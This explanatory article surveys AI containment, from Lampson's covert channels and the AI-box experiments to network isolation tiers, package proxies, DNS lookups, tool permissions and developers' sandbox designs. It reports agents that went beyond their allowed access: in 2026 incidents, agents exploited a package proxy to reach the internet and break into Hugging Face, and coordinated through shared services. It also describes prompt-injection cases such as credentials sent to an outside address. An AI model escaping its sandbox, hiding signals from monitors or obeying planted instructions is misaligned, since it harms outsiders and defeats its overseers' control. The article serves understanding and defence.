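# AI containment in practice: air gaps, restricted internet access, limited tools, and how these limits are loosened

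## What AI containment is and where the idea came from

AI containment is the practice of restricting an artificial intelligence system's environment to limit what it can reach or change, without relying on the system to behave well. The developer decides in advance which networks, files, tools, credentials and other programs the system can access. This limits the damage from a failure, whether the cause is a bug, a misread instruction, a hostile input or a goal that nobody intended. Computer scientists were studying a version of the problem by the early 1970s. Writers on machine superintelligence took it up around 2000, largely as a thought experiment, and it became ordinary engineering work once language models began to run commands and browse the web.

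A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it act. When a programmer tells the agent to fix a bug, the model proposes a step, such as opening a file or running a test. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists planning, tool use, memory and autonomy as the features that separate agents from a chatbot that only replies. A model's tool access is the set of functions it may call.

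To fix the bug, the agent has to read a few source files, edit one or two and run the tests. On an ordinary work laptop, it could reach a good deal more:

- It can read, overwrite or delete any file that the programmer can, including work unrelated to the bug. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine in which the model's code and commands run, can hold a copy of this one project. A mistaken deletion then costs a copy.
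- It can find credentials, meaning the passwords and access keys stored on the machine, and with them act as the programmer elsewhere. If the sandbox holds only a short-lived key to this project, an error in one place cannot spread to every account the programmer has.
- It can contact internal services such as databases and deployment systems, some of which trust any request from inside the company network. Cutting the sandbox off from them keeps a half-tested fix away from customer records and the live product.
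- It can use the internet to fetch a software library, and equally to send private code to a stranger or to probe somebody else's server. Egress control, a set of rules on which outside addresses a system may contact, stops this, usually with an allowlist: the permitted destinations are on the list and everything else is refused.
- It can exchange messages or files with other agents, which may have access that it lacks. Separate workspaces stop one agent from borrowing another's reach or passing on a bad instruction.

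The guiding rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give a system only the access its current task needs. A system's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. The unrestricted agent on the laptop could damage much of the company, while the same agent in a sandbox, with one narrowly scoped key and a short allowlist, could damage roughly one project. A developer can also add approval prompts, which ask a person to allow a particular action before the agent takes it.

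None of this assumes that the model is malicious. Chhabra and colleagues describe a mid-2025 flaw in Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant, that let emails with planted instructions make it send out sensitive data without any action by the user. The mistake was to assume that an incoming message is only something to read. Their survey also cites tests in which 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to planted instructions, and all were vulnerable to attacks that exploited one agent's trust in another. Those rates apply to agents of that time, but the case for a boundary doesn't depend on the exact rate, because blocking an address works regardless of who wrote the instruction to contact it.

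### Four settings, beginning with training

Developers need boundaries in training, in evaluation, in use inside the company and in products, and no single boundary suits all four. During an evaluation, testers may ask a model for the very behaviour they fear, such as breaking into a mock network, so it is very important to isolate the mock network from real ones. In 2026, several models under test reached real organisations. Staff who use a new model inside the company may connect it to valuable code and to the machines they use to build its successors. In a product, the customer connects the agent to accounts and files that the developer never sees, so the customer has to set much of the boundary.

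The oldest part of training a language model is more or less safe. The model first learns by predicting the next piece of stored text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the text and adjusts the model, and only numbers leave the machine.

Developers teach a model to use tools by giving it a task, letting it try, scoring the outcome and adjusting the model so that successful attempts become more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. In each attempt, the model runs real commands on a computer. If the task involves the live web, it also sends requests to other people's servers. The model tries many courses of action that nobody chose for it, before anyone has tested the finished version. Containment that began at release would therefore miss a long period when the model was already acting and its behaviour was least understood.

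An air gap, which strictly means no network connection, would remove the risk to outsiders from those requests. It would also cut the model off from the live web it was supposed to learn to use, so the developer would first have to build a substitute inside the isolated system.

### Keeping the model in and keeping thieves out

Containment restricts what a running AI system can do. It is easy to confuse with protecting model weights, which means stopping spies, criminals and dishonest employees from copying them. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and somebody who copies them can run the model elsewhere, free of the developer's restrictions.

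Protecting a model's weights from theft does not contain the model, and containing it does not protect the weights. A company could guard the weights perfectly and still let the model send harmful commands over an open connection, while an employee could copy the weights of a model with no network connection onto a drive and carry them out. The two jobs overlap when a model might copy out its own weights. Because the files are large, a cap on outgoing data hinders both a thief and the model. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expected a laboratory with a working prototype of human-level AI to attract espionage, and listed that separately from the danger of the system escaping on its own.

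### The confinement problem

The distinction is older than the AI debate. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service. The customer has to give the service confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson noted that the service, which may be proprietary, also needs protection from the customer, but he set that aside as a separate problem. He focused on programs that already have legitimate access to data and may leak it.

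He observed that leaks are worse than bad work in that they generally leave no sign, whereas a customer who gets wrong answers has those answers as evidence.

Lampson listed six ways a service could leak a customer's data. The service can write the data to a file that the service's owner later reads, or encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner must see. It can also vary how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, so that another program on the same machine can read the message from changes in the machine's speed. Noise doesn't prevent this, because codes from information theory can get a message through reliably, if slowly, as long as the service has any effect on the machine. Lampson called such paths covert channels, meaning channels that nobody intended for communication.

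He then looked for rules that would close them. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. If it also makes no calls on any other program, it is totally isolated, which is enough to confine it. Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical", because even an ordinary request to the supervisor (now called the operating system) counts as a call. His alternative was to trust the supervisor and confine every untrusted program that the confined one calls. The customer, not the service, would determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The supervisor would enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Where that is too inefficient, the customer can accept a leak and limit its rate.

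Two of Lampson's points apply to AI almost unchanged. First, he described confinement as a constraint on a program while it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. Containment differs from training a model to behave well in the same way. Second, confinement is only as good as the list of channels through which a program could leak information. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he presented his six examples as the full range he had been able to think of.

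Lampson's account fits AI agents less well in other ways. His service leaked because its human owner had written it to leak, while an AI agent may find a channel in the course of its task. The agent may also keep notes from one session to the next, which Lampson's first rule forbids.

### The AI-box experiments

Lampson's customer never had to talk to the program, but once people imagined confining a machine more intelligent than themselves, they began to worry about conversation as a channel. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, published an account of a dispute he kept having. One side proposed keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. The other side replied that the AI would persuade people to release it, because the humans were the weak point in its security. The first side could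 not imagine anything the AI could say that would persuade them.

Yudkowsky answered with a game in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, over private text chat, for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum. He won both the first trial, in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and the second, that July, with $20 at stake. He could not offer real money or favours, and tricking the gatekeeper into accidentally typing the words that would release him did not count. The gatekeeper could use any argument, or none, but had to keep talking. Both players promised to reveal only the result.

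One rule of Yudkowsky's AI-box game now looks odd. A gatekeeper could give the AI "input-only" internet access, enough to request web pages, without losing, although Yudkowsky thought a real AI could obviously use this access to escape. The game tested persuasion and did not cover less conspicuous ways of escaping.

Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing-list message headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that he meant the experiments only for people who said nothing could persuade them if they did not wish to be persuaded. One honest defeat is enough to refute a claim that absolute. If a human player can win, a far more persuasive machine presumably could too.

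The results can't be used to estimate how often gatekeepers fail. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on a site for AI safety research, records that Yudkowsky and another player, Justin Corwin, won many games but not all. It lists five trials by Yudkowsky, 26 by Corwin and the log of one game between two other people. Yudkowsky chose opponents who advocated boxing and could not imagine losing, so they were not a representative sample. He has not published his transcripts because, he said, readers would insist that the winning argument would not have worked on them. He is probably right, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why a gatekeeper gave in or from training the next one to resist.

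The gatekeeper's task was also easier than a real gatekeeper's in some ways and harder in others. The gatekeeper had to hold out against a human opponent for only a couple of hours, while a real one might face a more capable system for years. But losing the game had no terrible consequences, and the rules left the whole decision to one person who could not walk away or consult a colleague. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and suggested trying committees of gatekeepers. The results still support a modest design rule, that containment should not depend on one person's resolve in a conversation with the contained system.

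### Leakproof worlds and oracles

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers took up the same question without the game. He proposed creating advanced AI inside a simulated world, watching how it behaved there, and connecting it to our own world only if it turned out to be benign. Ideally, no information would leak out of the simulation, but Chalmers argued that this is impossible, or at least pointless. A system that is useful or interesting to people must affect them in some way, and just observing it lets information out. If the system knows it has observers and can communicate with them, it can tell them about the diseases it would cure if they freed it. Even without a conversation, a system that had learned enough about human psychology from human texts could behave in whatever way would get it released.

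So information must be kept from leaking in as well as out, which rules out talking with the system or giving it a library of human writing. Chalmers thought a superintelligence would almost certainly get out anyway. He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier, weaker systems, where they would probably allow a period of observation. He also considered them much safer than giving such systems bodies.

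Yampolskiy (2011), a computer scientist, responded in *Leakproofing the singularity* with a formal definition of the "AI confinement problem" and a protocol that might delay harm while people got some benefit from the system. According to Babcock and colleagues, his work ranks kinds of communication by how much information they share, and one strict option allows only a handful of yes-or-no questions, with the answers shuffled before anyone sees them. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, messages, which gives the system little room to persuade anyone. This applies Lampson's ceiling on leaks to a conversation. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy still called long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped for a protocol that would improve safety.

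Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined a less drastic arrangement, the oracle, which is an AI that only answers questions. An oracle cannot act directly but keeps most of an AI's usefulness. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. An oracle can still affect the world because people act on its answers. Armstrong's related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists traps, social engineering and dependence on the oracle among the dangers. Dependence can arise without any deception. For example, a ministry that followed an oracle's budget advice every year would have given it control of the budget, even if the oracle had no access to the ministry's accounts.

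Sandboxing the coding agent has the same limitation. However strict the sandbox, the programmer eventually runs the repaired code in production. The sandbox limits only what the agent does while it works, so somebody has to check the code by other means.

Defenders of oracles do not deny this. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concedes that oracles are "not particularly safe" but argues that they are still strictly safer than AIs that can act freely, and that further precautions can be added. That seems right, because a system that can harm people only through its readers has fewer routes to harm than one that can also act directly, and its answers can be read slowly, sceptically or by several people. But the argument works best when the answers are few and easy to check, and people most want an oracle for questions whose answers they cannot check themselves.

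### A box that people would use

The other standing objection to containment is that each further limit on a system's communication makes it safer but less useful. A system contained tightly enough to be safe may be of little use, and somebody else will build a useful one. Babcock and colleagues gave the fullest answer in the early literature by dropping the assumption that every system needs the same standard of containment.

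They proposed three grades of containment, based on what researchers would tolerate. Light containment uses ordinary tools such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes. It costs little, and suits groups that do not expect to build human-level AI but want protection in case they do so by accident. Medium containment adds costs that stay within the same order of magnitude, such as specialised hardware, live outside supervision tested with drills, and steps to stop the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is for a superintelligence, and includes Yampolskiy's shuffled answers and computation on encrypted data. But according to the paper, competition would probably put these measures "out of bounds", because anyone who adopted them would fall behind.

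Babcock and colleagues agreed with the sceptics that containment is not a long-term solution. They wanted it as a tool for testing, so that developers could find and repair faults in a system before relying on it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three authors, explains why such testing needs containment. Testing an AI of human-level intelligence or above may itself be unsafe, because the system could have incentives to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous.

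That purpose explains why the 2017 guidelines recommend more than an air gap. Disconnecting a laboratory from the internet does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. A model that could alter its own test results might pass, and people would then connect it to the internet themselves. The guidelines recommend several dissimilar barriers, one inside another, with tripwires that shut the system down when they detect an anomaly. Relying on any single barrier was risky because critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product that the guidelines examined.

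Parts of the design are out of date. Babcock and colleagues assumed that researchers would control everything the system learned from and could keep books on psychology and computer security away from it. Developers instead trained language models on vast collections of human text, which is close to the opposite of what Chalmers and the guidelines advised. The paper also described a cluster of machines in one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. A tool-using agent is hard to train or sell under those conditions.

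Its remarks about people have held up better. The authors feared that developers would ignore or switch off a tripwire that seemed to raise false alarms. They also thought a secure container might be usable only up to a point, after which a researcher would get around a limitation by breaking something essential to the container's security.

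## Network isolation, from the air gap to the open internet

The cluster that Babcock and colleagues described, with machines connected to each other but not to the internet, is near the strict end of a range. At the open end, an agent can contact any public address while staff and software watch what it does. The arrangements in between let some traffic through, and each depends on an assumption that may be false.

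A language model can reach a network only through the machines that run its tools and code, and these can have different kinds of access. Its browser tool may run on a server that fetches web pages while its code runs in a sandbox with no connection. If the model can copy text from one to the other, anything it reads on the web can end up in the sandbox.

| Degree of access | What traffic passes | Work it allows | Main cost | Assumption that must hold |
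|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical air gap | None over a network; people carry data in and out | Training on stored text, tests with stored problems | Staff work on site and bring in every update by hand | Nobody adds a connection, and whatever people carry across is safe |
| Logical isolation on shared hardware | Traffic within the isolated group | The same, plus remote management and rented computers | Constant upkeep of the software that keeps groups apart | That software has no flaw an agent can use, and the shared hardware carries no signals |
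| Single-purpose proxy | Requests to one intermediary, for example for software packages | Building and running ordinary software | Patching and watching the intermediary | The intermediary does only its one job, whatever an agent sends it |
| Allowlist | Traffic to the listed addresses | Use of chosen outside services | Reviewing the list and removing old entries | No listed service relays traffic or does anything else harmful |
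| Read-only browsing | Requests that fetch pages from most public sites | Research and current information | Exposure to hostile text; no forms or purchases | Fetching a page changes nothing and gives nothing away |
| Open internet with monitoring | Almost anything | Most of what a person can do online | Reviewers, logs and the risk to outsiders | Somebody notices a harmful action and stops it in time |

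The order is only approximate, since a badly flawed proxy can give an agent more reach than a long allowlist of harmless sites.

Logical isolation separates systems with software instead of physically disconnecting them. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, so several can run on one physical machine and, in principle, stay separate. A container is lighter and shares the core of the host's operating system. Network rules separate traffic that travels over the same equipment. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson pointed out in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face* (July 2026) that these safeguards are code and rules written by people, so they can contain errors, and that models are getting better at finding those errors.

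OpenAI later tested this by telling teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses in its research environments. According to its statement of October 2026, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents escaped from virtual machines and found ways to signal to each other through shared hardware, which are covert channels of the kind Lampson described in 1973. They did not find a route to the internet that they could easily use without being detected by the company's monitors.

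Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) had described an allowlist in use. The research network blocks all outgoing traffic by default, and staff list the destinations it may contact. Private links to cloud services replace routes over the internet, which keeps the list short. Some higher-risk tasks run in containers with an extra layer of isolation. The post also described allowing exceptions as "vital" in some cases, with other controls to compensate. An exception is a relaxation by decision when someone with authority grants it for a stated reason, but the limit has weakened by drift if the exception is still there a year after the experiment ended because nobody thought to remove it.

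An allowlist limits which sites an agent can reach but gives less control over what the agent does there. A code-hosting site that supplies a library will often accept uploads too, so a second rule is needed to stop the agent from uploading.

Read-only browsing has a similar gap, because websites can break the convention that fetching a page changes nothing on the server. Sites can also see from each request what the agent was looking for. Searching a stored copy of the web avoids most of these problems, but the information is older. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes such a setting for organisations with strict rules on data, in which ChatGPT searches pages that OpenAI has already indexed and cached, and makes no live search when the user asks a question.

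When a model has open internet access, containment depends on how fast the monitoring works. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, a French news report, describes a September 2026 incident at OpenAI in which a reviewer picked up a top-priority alert within about 15 minutes. The model carried on for nearly two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, and a program can do a lot in that time.

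### One request for a software package

Almost every programming task needs other people's software libraries, so a very common compromise is to let a coding agent contact only one machine outside its sandbox, a single-purpose package proxy. The proxy is a server inside the company that fetches libraries from public collections and keeps copies. An agent that needs a library for reading spreadsheets, for example, can get it from the proxy.

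1. The agent runs an install command. Staff have set the installer to use the company's proxy, so it prepares a request for that server and not for the public collection.
2. The installer knows the proxy by name but needs its numeric address. It sends the name to a lookup server, which returns the address.
3. A firewall checks the request against its rules. The proxy is the one permitted destination, so the request goes through.
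4. The proxy searches its stored copies. If it has the library, it sends a copy back, and nothing leaves the company.
5. If it has no copy, the proxy opens its own connection to the public collection, downloads the library, stores it and passes it on to the sandbox.
6. The sandbox installs the library. If that library depends on others, the sequence starts again for each of them.

The sandbox never contacted the internet itself, but in the fifth step its request caused another machine to do so. The firewall enforced its rule perfectly, but that doesn't guarantee that the agent cannot reach the internet. The proxy would also have to do nothing except fetch packages, whatever request it received. A package proxy is a large program that interprets requests, handles many file formats and manages its own users and permissions. If a flaw in any of that code lets an agent take control of the proxy,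 the agent gains whatever access the proxy has.

The proxy is therefore part of the boundary and needs the same scrutiny as the sandbox. This is easy to miss because the proxy looks like a convenience for programmers, and most companies that write software already run one for reasons unrelated to AI.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recounts how this assumption failed at OpenAI. Agents in the company's training and evaluation systems were allowed to connect to the outside only through a package proxy. By late May 2026, they had found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and reached the open internet. In July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

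A developer can remove the fifth step by copying the libraries it expects agents to need into the proxy, then cutting the proxy's outside connection. Agents can still install the copied libraries, but taking over the proxy would not give them internet access. Researchers have to wait when a library is missing, and between refreshes they work with old versions, some of which will have security flaws fixed in later releases. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the work needs new libraries or versions. A fixed set of training tasks should rarely need them.

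### Shared services, name lookup and configuration

Every sandbox needs packages, and most need somewhere to store files and send logs. Running one service for all of them is cheaper than running one for each, but then every agent can reach it, and it may carry material between sandboxes that have no direct connection. Disconnecting a shared proxy from the internet does not prevent this. In Green's account, the agents had separate sandboxes but could all write to the proxy, so they also used it as a message board and divided up work there.

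Shared services also tend to enforce their own security limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in assistants that people run on their own computers, including OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The paper treats the model as an untrusted user and the software around it as the operating system, with a gateway that manages the agent's traffic with the outside. The researchers tested four agents and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents enforced their limits on file access at the same level of privilege as the code that processed incoming material, so those limits offer little protection once an attacker controls that code.

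A large developer's training system differs from an assistant on somebody's laptop, so the failures don't transfer directly. The same reasoning still applies, because a proxy that both reads an agent's requests and decides what the agent may do has the same weakness. Pirch and colleagues also concluded that well-established operating-system techniques could fix many of the faults, although running the agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

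Name lookups are easy to overlook because they happen before a connection is made. The domain name system, or DNS, translates names into the numeric addresses that computers use to find each other. When a company's lookup server does not know a name, it normally asks other servers on the internet. This sends a small message out and brings a small one back, even if the firewall blocks every ordinary connection. An engineer who blocks those connections but leaves lookups alone has assumed that a lookup can carry only an address. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI attributes the September 2026 incident to a DNS misconfiguration.

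The remedy is to let an isolated machine look up only the few services it may use, and to configure its lookup server never to forward queries. This is hard to apply everywhere because many programs look up names in the background and stop working when they get no answer.

Configuration errors that grant too much access persist because nobody complains about them. When a permission is missing, somebody's experiment stops working and staff soon hear about it. Over time, staff loosen the settings in response to these complaints, with no equally strong pressure to tighten them.

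The risk of a gap also grows with the number of changes. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose position the company had confirmed, wrote on X in September 2026 that training needs access to many different resources and tools. According to Infocom, a Greek trade publication, he said that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the environments in which models train. Suppose, for illustration, that these researchers are careful enough that each change has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening a gap, independent of the others. After a thousand changes, the probability of at least one gap would still be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

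Automatic checks reduce configuration errors. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that its systems enforced the expected configuration on every change to the infrastructure, usually several times a day, and that more than one person had to approve changes before they went live. The automatic checks catch settings that differ from the plan, but not errors in the plan itself, such as a decision to leave name lookups unfiltered.

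### What a strict air gap would cost

The obvious suggestion for dealing with the many weak points in software boundaries is to unplug the machines. The OpenAI engineer reported that almost every post he wrote drew five to ten comments suggesting this, which he took as a sign of how little the public understood about how laboratories train and test models.

His employer, OpenAI, had addressed the idea in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). OpenAI accepted that separating networks is a powerful way to protect sensitive systems such as the controls of critical infrastructure, but called "airgap" "an underspecified term" that plays down the design work and compromises involved when a service is inherently connected. This is a fair complaint about language, since people use the term both for a machine in a locked room with no network cable and for a rented cluster that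 engineers manage from home.

The post contrasted model weights with secrets that owners can keep offline because they rarely need them. Organisations that vouch for the identity of websites can permanently isolate their most important keys, and cryptocurrency holders can keep theirs in offline "cold wallets". Model weights, however, get nearly all their value from online use, because customers have to send requests to the machines that hold them and researchers have to load them onto other machines to develop new models.

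The argument about customers rules out an air gap for a product, but it doesn't apply to a model in training, which has no customers. The case against an air gap during training rests on the burden it would put on researchers. According to Infocom, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune magazine in October 2026 that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or anywhere else. He also questioned whether the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

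An air gap would be a considerable burden. Researchers would have to be in the building to intervene in a training run that went wrong at midnight. Staff at a checkpoint would have to inspect every dataset, library and repair. Programmers who now rely on online AI assistants would need versions that ran inside the isolated network. Armed forces do develop software on disconnected networks, so this is possible. Starting early would let a company work out the inconveniences one at a time instead of having to impose them all at once in an emergency.

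But all of these difficulties concern the researchers' connection to the data centre, so they are not reasons to let the model reach the internet. Most of the argument over unplugging models confuses these two separate connections. Clubic reports that when OpenAI later moved its frontier (most advanced) models to an offline copy of the web, its researchers kept running experiments remotely. Adler's objection is therefore strong against a physical air gap but weak against logical isolation that blocks only the model's traffic.

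Remote work leaves a way in and out of an isolated network. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that managing computing infrastructure requires access to it. It preferred flexible isolation, in which AI systems could work offline, apart from the internet and other untrusted networks, and it wanted the networks that staff use for management to meet a similar standard. It thought this might suit its most sensitive work but not internet-facing tools. An agent that took over a researcher's session would have the researcher's access, so the isolation also depends on the security of the researcher's connection.

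OpenAI designed these measures to prevent theft. Its two posts from 2024 discuss hackers, dishonest insiders and the cloud provider's staff, but neither lists a model running inside the network as a possible intruder. An allowlist hinders both thieves and models, but a stolen file of weights should stand out in network traffic, while an agent can do harm with a few short requests that look like ordinary traffic.

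### How models gained access to the internet

OpenAI's systems give the clearest public record of how access widened. One of the earliest already had live web access during training, so the progression from closed to open was not steady.

That system was WebGPT, which OpenAI described in a paper in December 2021. It was a version of the GPT-3 language model that used a text-only browser to look things up before answering a question. The researchers connected it to the live web during both training and use so that it could give up-to-date answers on a wide range of subjects. They also noted that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to manufacture a source for its own answer, and that if this earned a higher score, reinforcement learning would make it more likely.

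The WebGPT researchers considered the risk of giving their model web access very low. Its browser could only send search queries and follow existing links, and the model was much too weak to use these abilities to gain broader ones. But later models were bound to be stronger, and a stronger model might be able to exploit any flaws in the browser. The researchers recognized that the risk would grow, and wrote that as models became more capable, developers should face a heavier burden of proof before giving them web access, even during training.

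ChatGPT had no browser when OpenAI released it as a research preview in November 2022, and it answered from what it had learned in training. OpenAI did not present the lack of web access as a containment measure.

The limits became explicit in March 2023, when OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside tools. OpenAI argued that a model confined to its training data was out of date and could do little for users beyond writing text. The new browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, because transactions could go wrong in more ways. A separate tool, the code interpreter, ran programs in a sandbox with no internet connection. OpenAI conceded that this made the tool less useful but called it the right initial trade-off. OpenAI also let other companies connect their own services, some of which could place orders or make bookings, so a user could have read-only access to the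 web in general and still act through a few selected firms.

By January 2025, OpenAI was letting a model act on ordinary websites. Its Operator agent could do everyday errands by clicking, typing and filling in forms in a browser, much as a person does. The reason for the earlier ban on forms still applied, but OpenAI now relied on other safeguards, including asking the user to confirm before important steps.

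Coding agents went through the same change much faster. In May 2025, OpenAI launched Codex, an agent that works on a user's code in a remote sandbox, with no internet access while the agent was working. A setup stage downloaded the necessary packages first, before the agent could influence the downloads. In early June, less than three weeks later, OpenAI let users turn internet access on. It said agents needed to install or upgrade packages during a task and to run tests that relied on outside resources. Access remained off by default, and users who turned it on could limit which sites the agent reached and what types of request it made.

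OpenAI chose to loosen the limits in all of these product changes. It announced the changes, gave reasons and usually kept some narrower limit in place. The reasons were good, since an agent without current information or the right library often can't finish the job. But each reason described what the user would gain. The people who ran the websites an agent might visit had no part in the choice, although they bore some of the risk.

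Access during training is much harder to trace, because developers publish release notes for products but not for training environments. A user of LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, asked *how much do frontier llms code and browse while in training*. The user knew that developers could host an offline copy of the web, but evidently could not tell from what the companies had published whether all of them did so or whether some let the model browse the live internet.

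In October 2026 OpenAI said that it had removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training, which confirms that at least one company had been allowing it. According to Clubic, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had cut off the internet for all its internal evaluations about two weeks before OpenAI explained its new policy. Neither fact shows when the companies began allowing internet access or how much of their work involved it. Some environments were much more restricted, but the agents with only a package proxy still reached the internet.

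It is also unclear how much live access contributed. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company thinks training and "most evaluation" do not need it. If so, researchers put other people's servers at risk partly to avoid building a substitute. That is easier to judge in hindsight, since a stored web large enough to train an agent takes time and money to assemble, and Infocom notes that nobody yet knows whether models will learn as well from it.

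## Tool access, permissions and human approval

An agent without internet access can still do a lot of damage with the tools it was deliberately given. It can delete a company database or email the wrong customer. Developers therefore limit an agent's individual actions as well as its connections.

### How the software handles a tool call

A language model only produces text. To run a command, it writes a request in a fixed format, and the program around it, often called the harness, decides what to do with the request. Suppose the bug-fixing agent wants to run the project's tests:

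1. The model writes a request that names a tool, here the command line, and gives the command. It can choose only from the tools that the harness offers.
2. The harness compares the request with its rules, which allow some actions at once, forbid others and leave the rest for a decision.
3. If the request needs a decision, the harness shows the user an approval prompt or passes the request to a classifier, a model that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable.
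4. The harness runs an approved command in the sandbox. The operating system stops the command if it tries to touch a file or network address outside the sandbox's limits.
5. The harness returns the output to the model as text, sometimes after scanning it for planted instructions, and the model chooses its next step.

Most requests skip the third step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automatic mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, immediately runs tools that only read or search. It also allows edits inside the project folder immediately, because the programmer can review and undo them later. Other commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the machine go to a classifier unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them.

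Checks by rules, people and classifiers all happen before a request runs, so a misleading request can pass them. For example, a command that appears to run tests may start a script that deletes files. The sandbox restricts what the script can do as it runs, so it blocks deletions outside the workspace. But it can't distinguish a sensible deletion inside the workspace from a mistaken one, so developers use both kinds of check.

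### What a permission covers

The simplest limit is to leave a tool out. This works well for a payment service but badly for the command line, which is a single tool with thousands of uses. Developers therefore write rules for particular commands. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company does this internally. Codex can list and view proposed code changes without asking, while rules block more dangerous commands or require approval for them. Administrators centrally set some limits that employees cannot override.

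A permission can also restrict what a tool may do to files. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder with read-only access, full editing access, or permission to edit but not delete. The last option suits someone who wants a folder of receipts sorted without losing any.

The agent also needs credentials for many tasks, and by default it often uses the user's. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares several arrangements. Putting a long-lived access key in the sandbox is the simplest and least secure. The agent can instead exchange proof of its identity for a key that soon expires. In the arrangement that Cloudflare sells, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds the key and cannot leak it. The agent can still misuse the key, because the proxy adds it to harmful requests too, unless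 somebody has written a rule against them.

Permissions also differ in how long they last. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Standing approvals are riskier because circumstances change. For example, a tool that runs on somebody else's server can start behaving differently after the user has approved it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) addresses this risk by narrowing what "always allow" means. In its user study, the ordinary "always allow" button gave unrestricted use of a tool, while the researchers' version limited each approval to a specific boundary.

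Even a narrow permission only approximates least privilege, because it is easier for software to check which folder an agent is in than whether an action belongs to the task. Programmers who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to.

### Three containers for Claude

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the company's containment designs and their failures in detail. It says the strength of the isolation should depend on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

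The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The code has no access to the user's computer, and its files last only for the session. This leaves little for Claude to damage, but Claude also can't work on the user's own files or in a lasting workspace. The main remaining risk is that code might break out of the container and reach Anthropic's systems or another customer's data.

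Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine because it would be of limited use without the files and tools there. At launch it could read freely but had to ask permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reasoned that programmers could understand these requests. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts, so Anthropic added an optional sandbox. The sandbox, which lets Claude write inside the workspace and blocks the network by default, reduced prompts by 84%.

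Two of the failures in Claude Code came from mistaken assumptions about trust. In one, Claude Code asked users whether they trusted a project folder but processed some of the folder's settings before they answered, so opening a stranger's project was enough to run the stranger's commands. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts before it processes the settings.

The other assumption was that users want what their instructions ask for. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented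 this, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

Cowork's users often cannot read commands, so Anthropic put Claude in a virtual machine where it can see only the folder the user has chosen, and credentials stay outside. In the first version, the program that runs the agent was also inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. So Anthropic moved the program out, left code execution inside, and judged that the change had minimal effect on security.

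It also moved out the connectors that users install on their own computers, because they were hard to audit inside and some needed access to other programs on the machine. This probably gave up more protection, since these connectors now run like any other software and administrators have to decide which to allow. Both changes deliberately loosened the limits to keep the product working.

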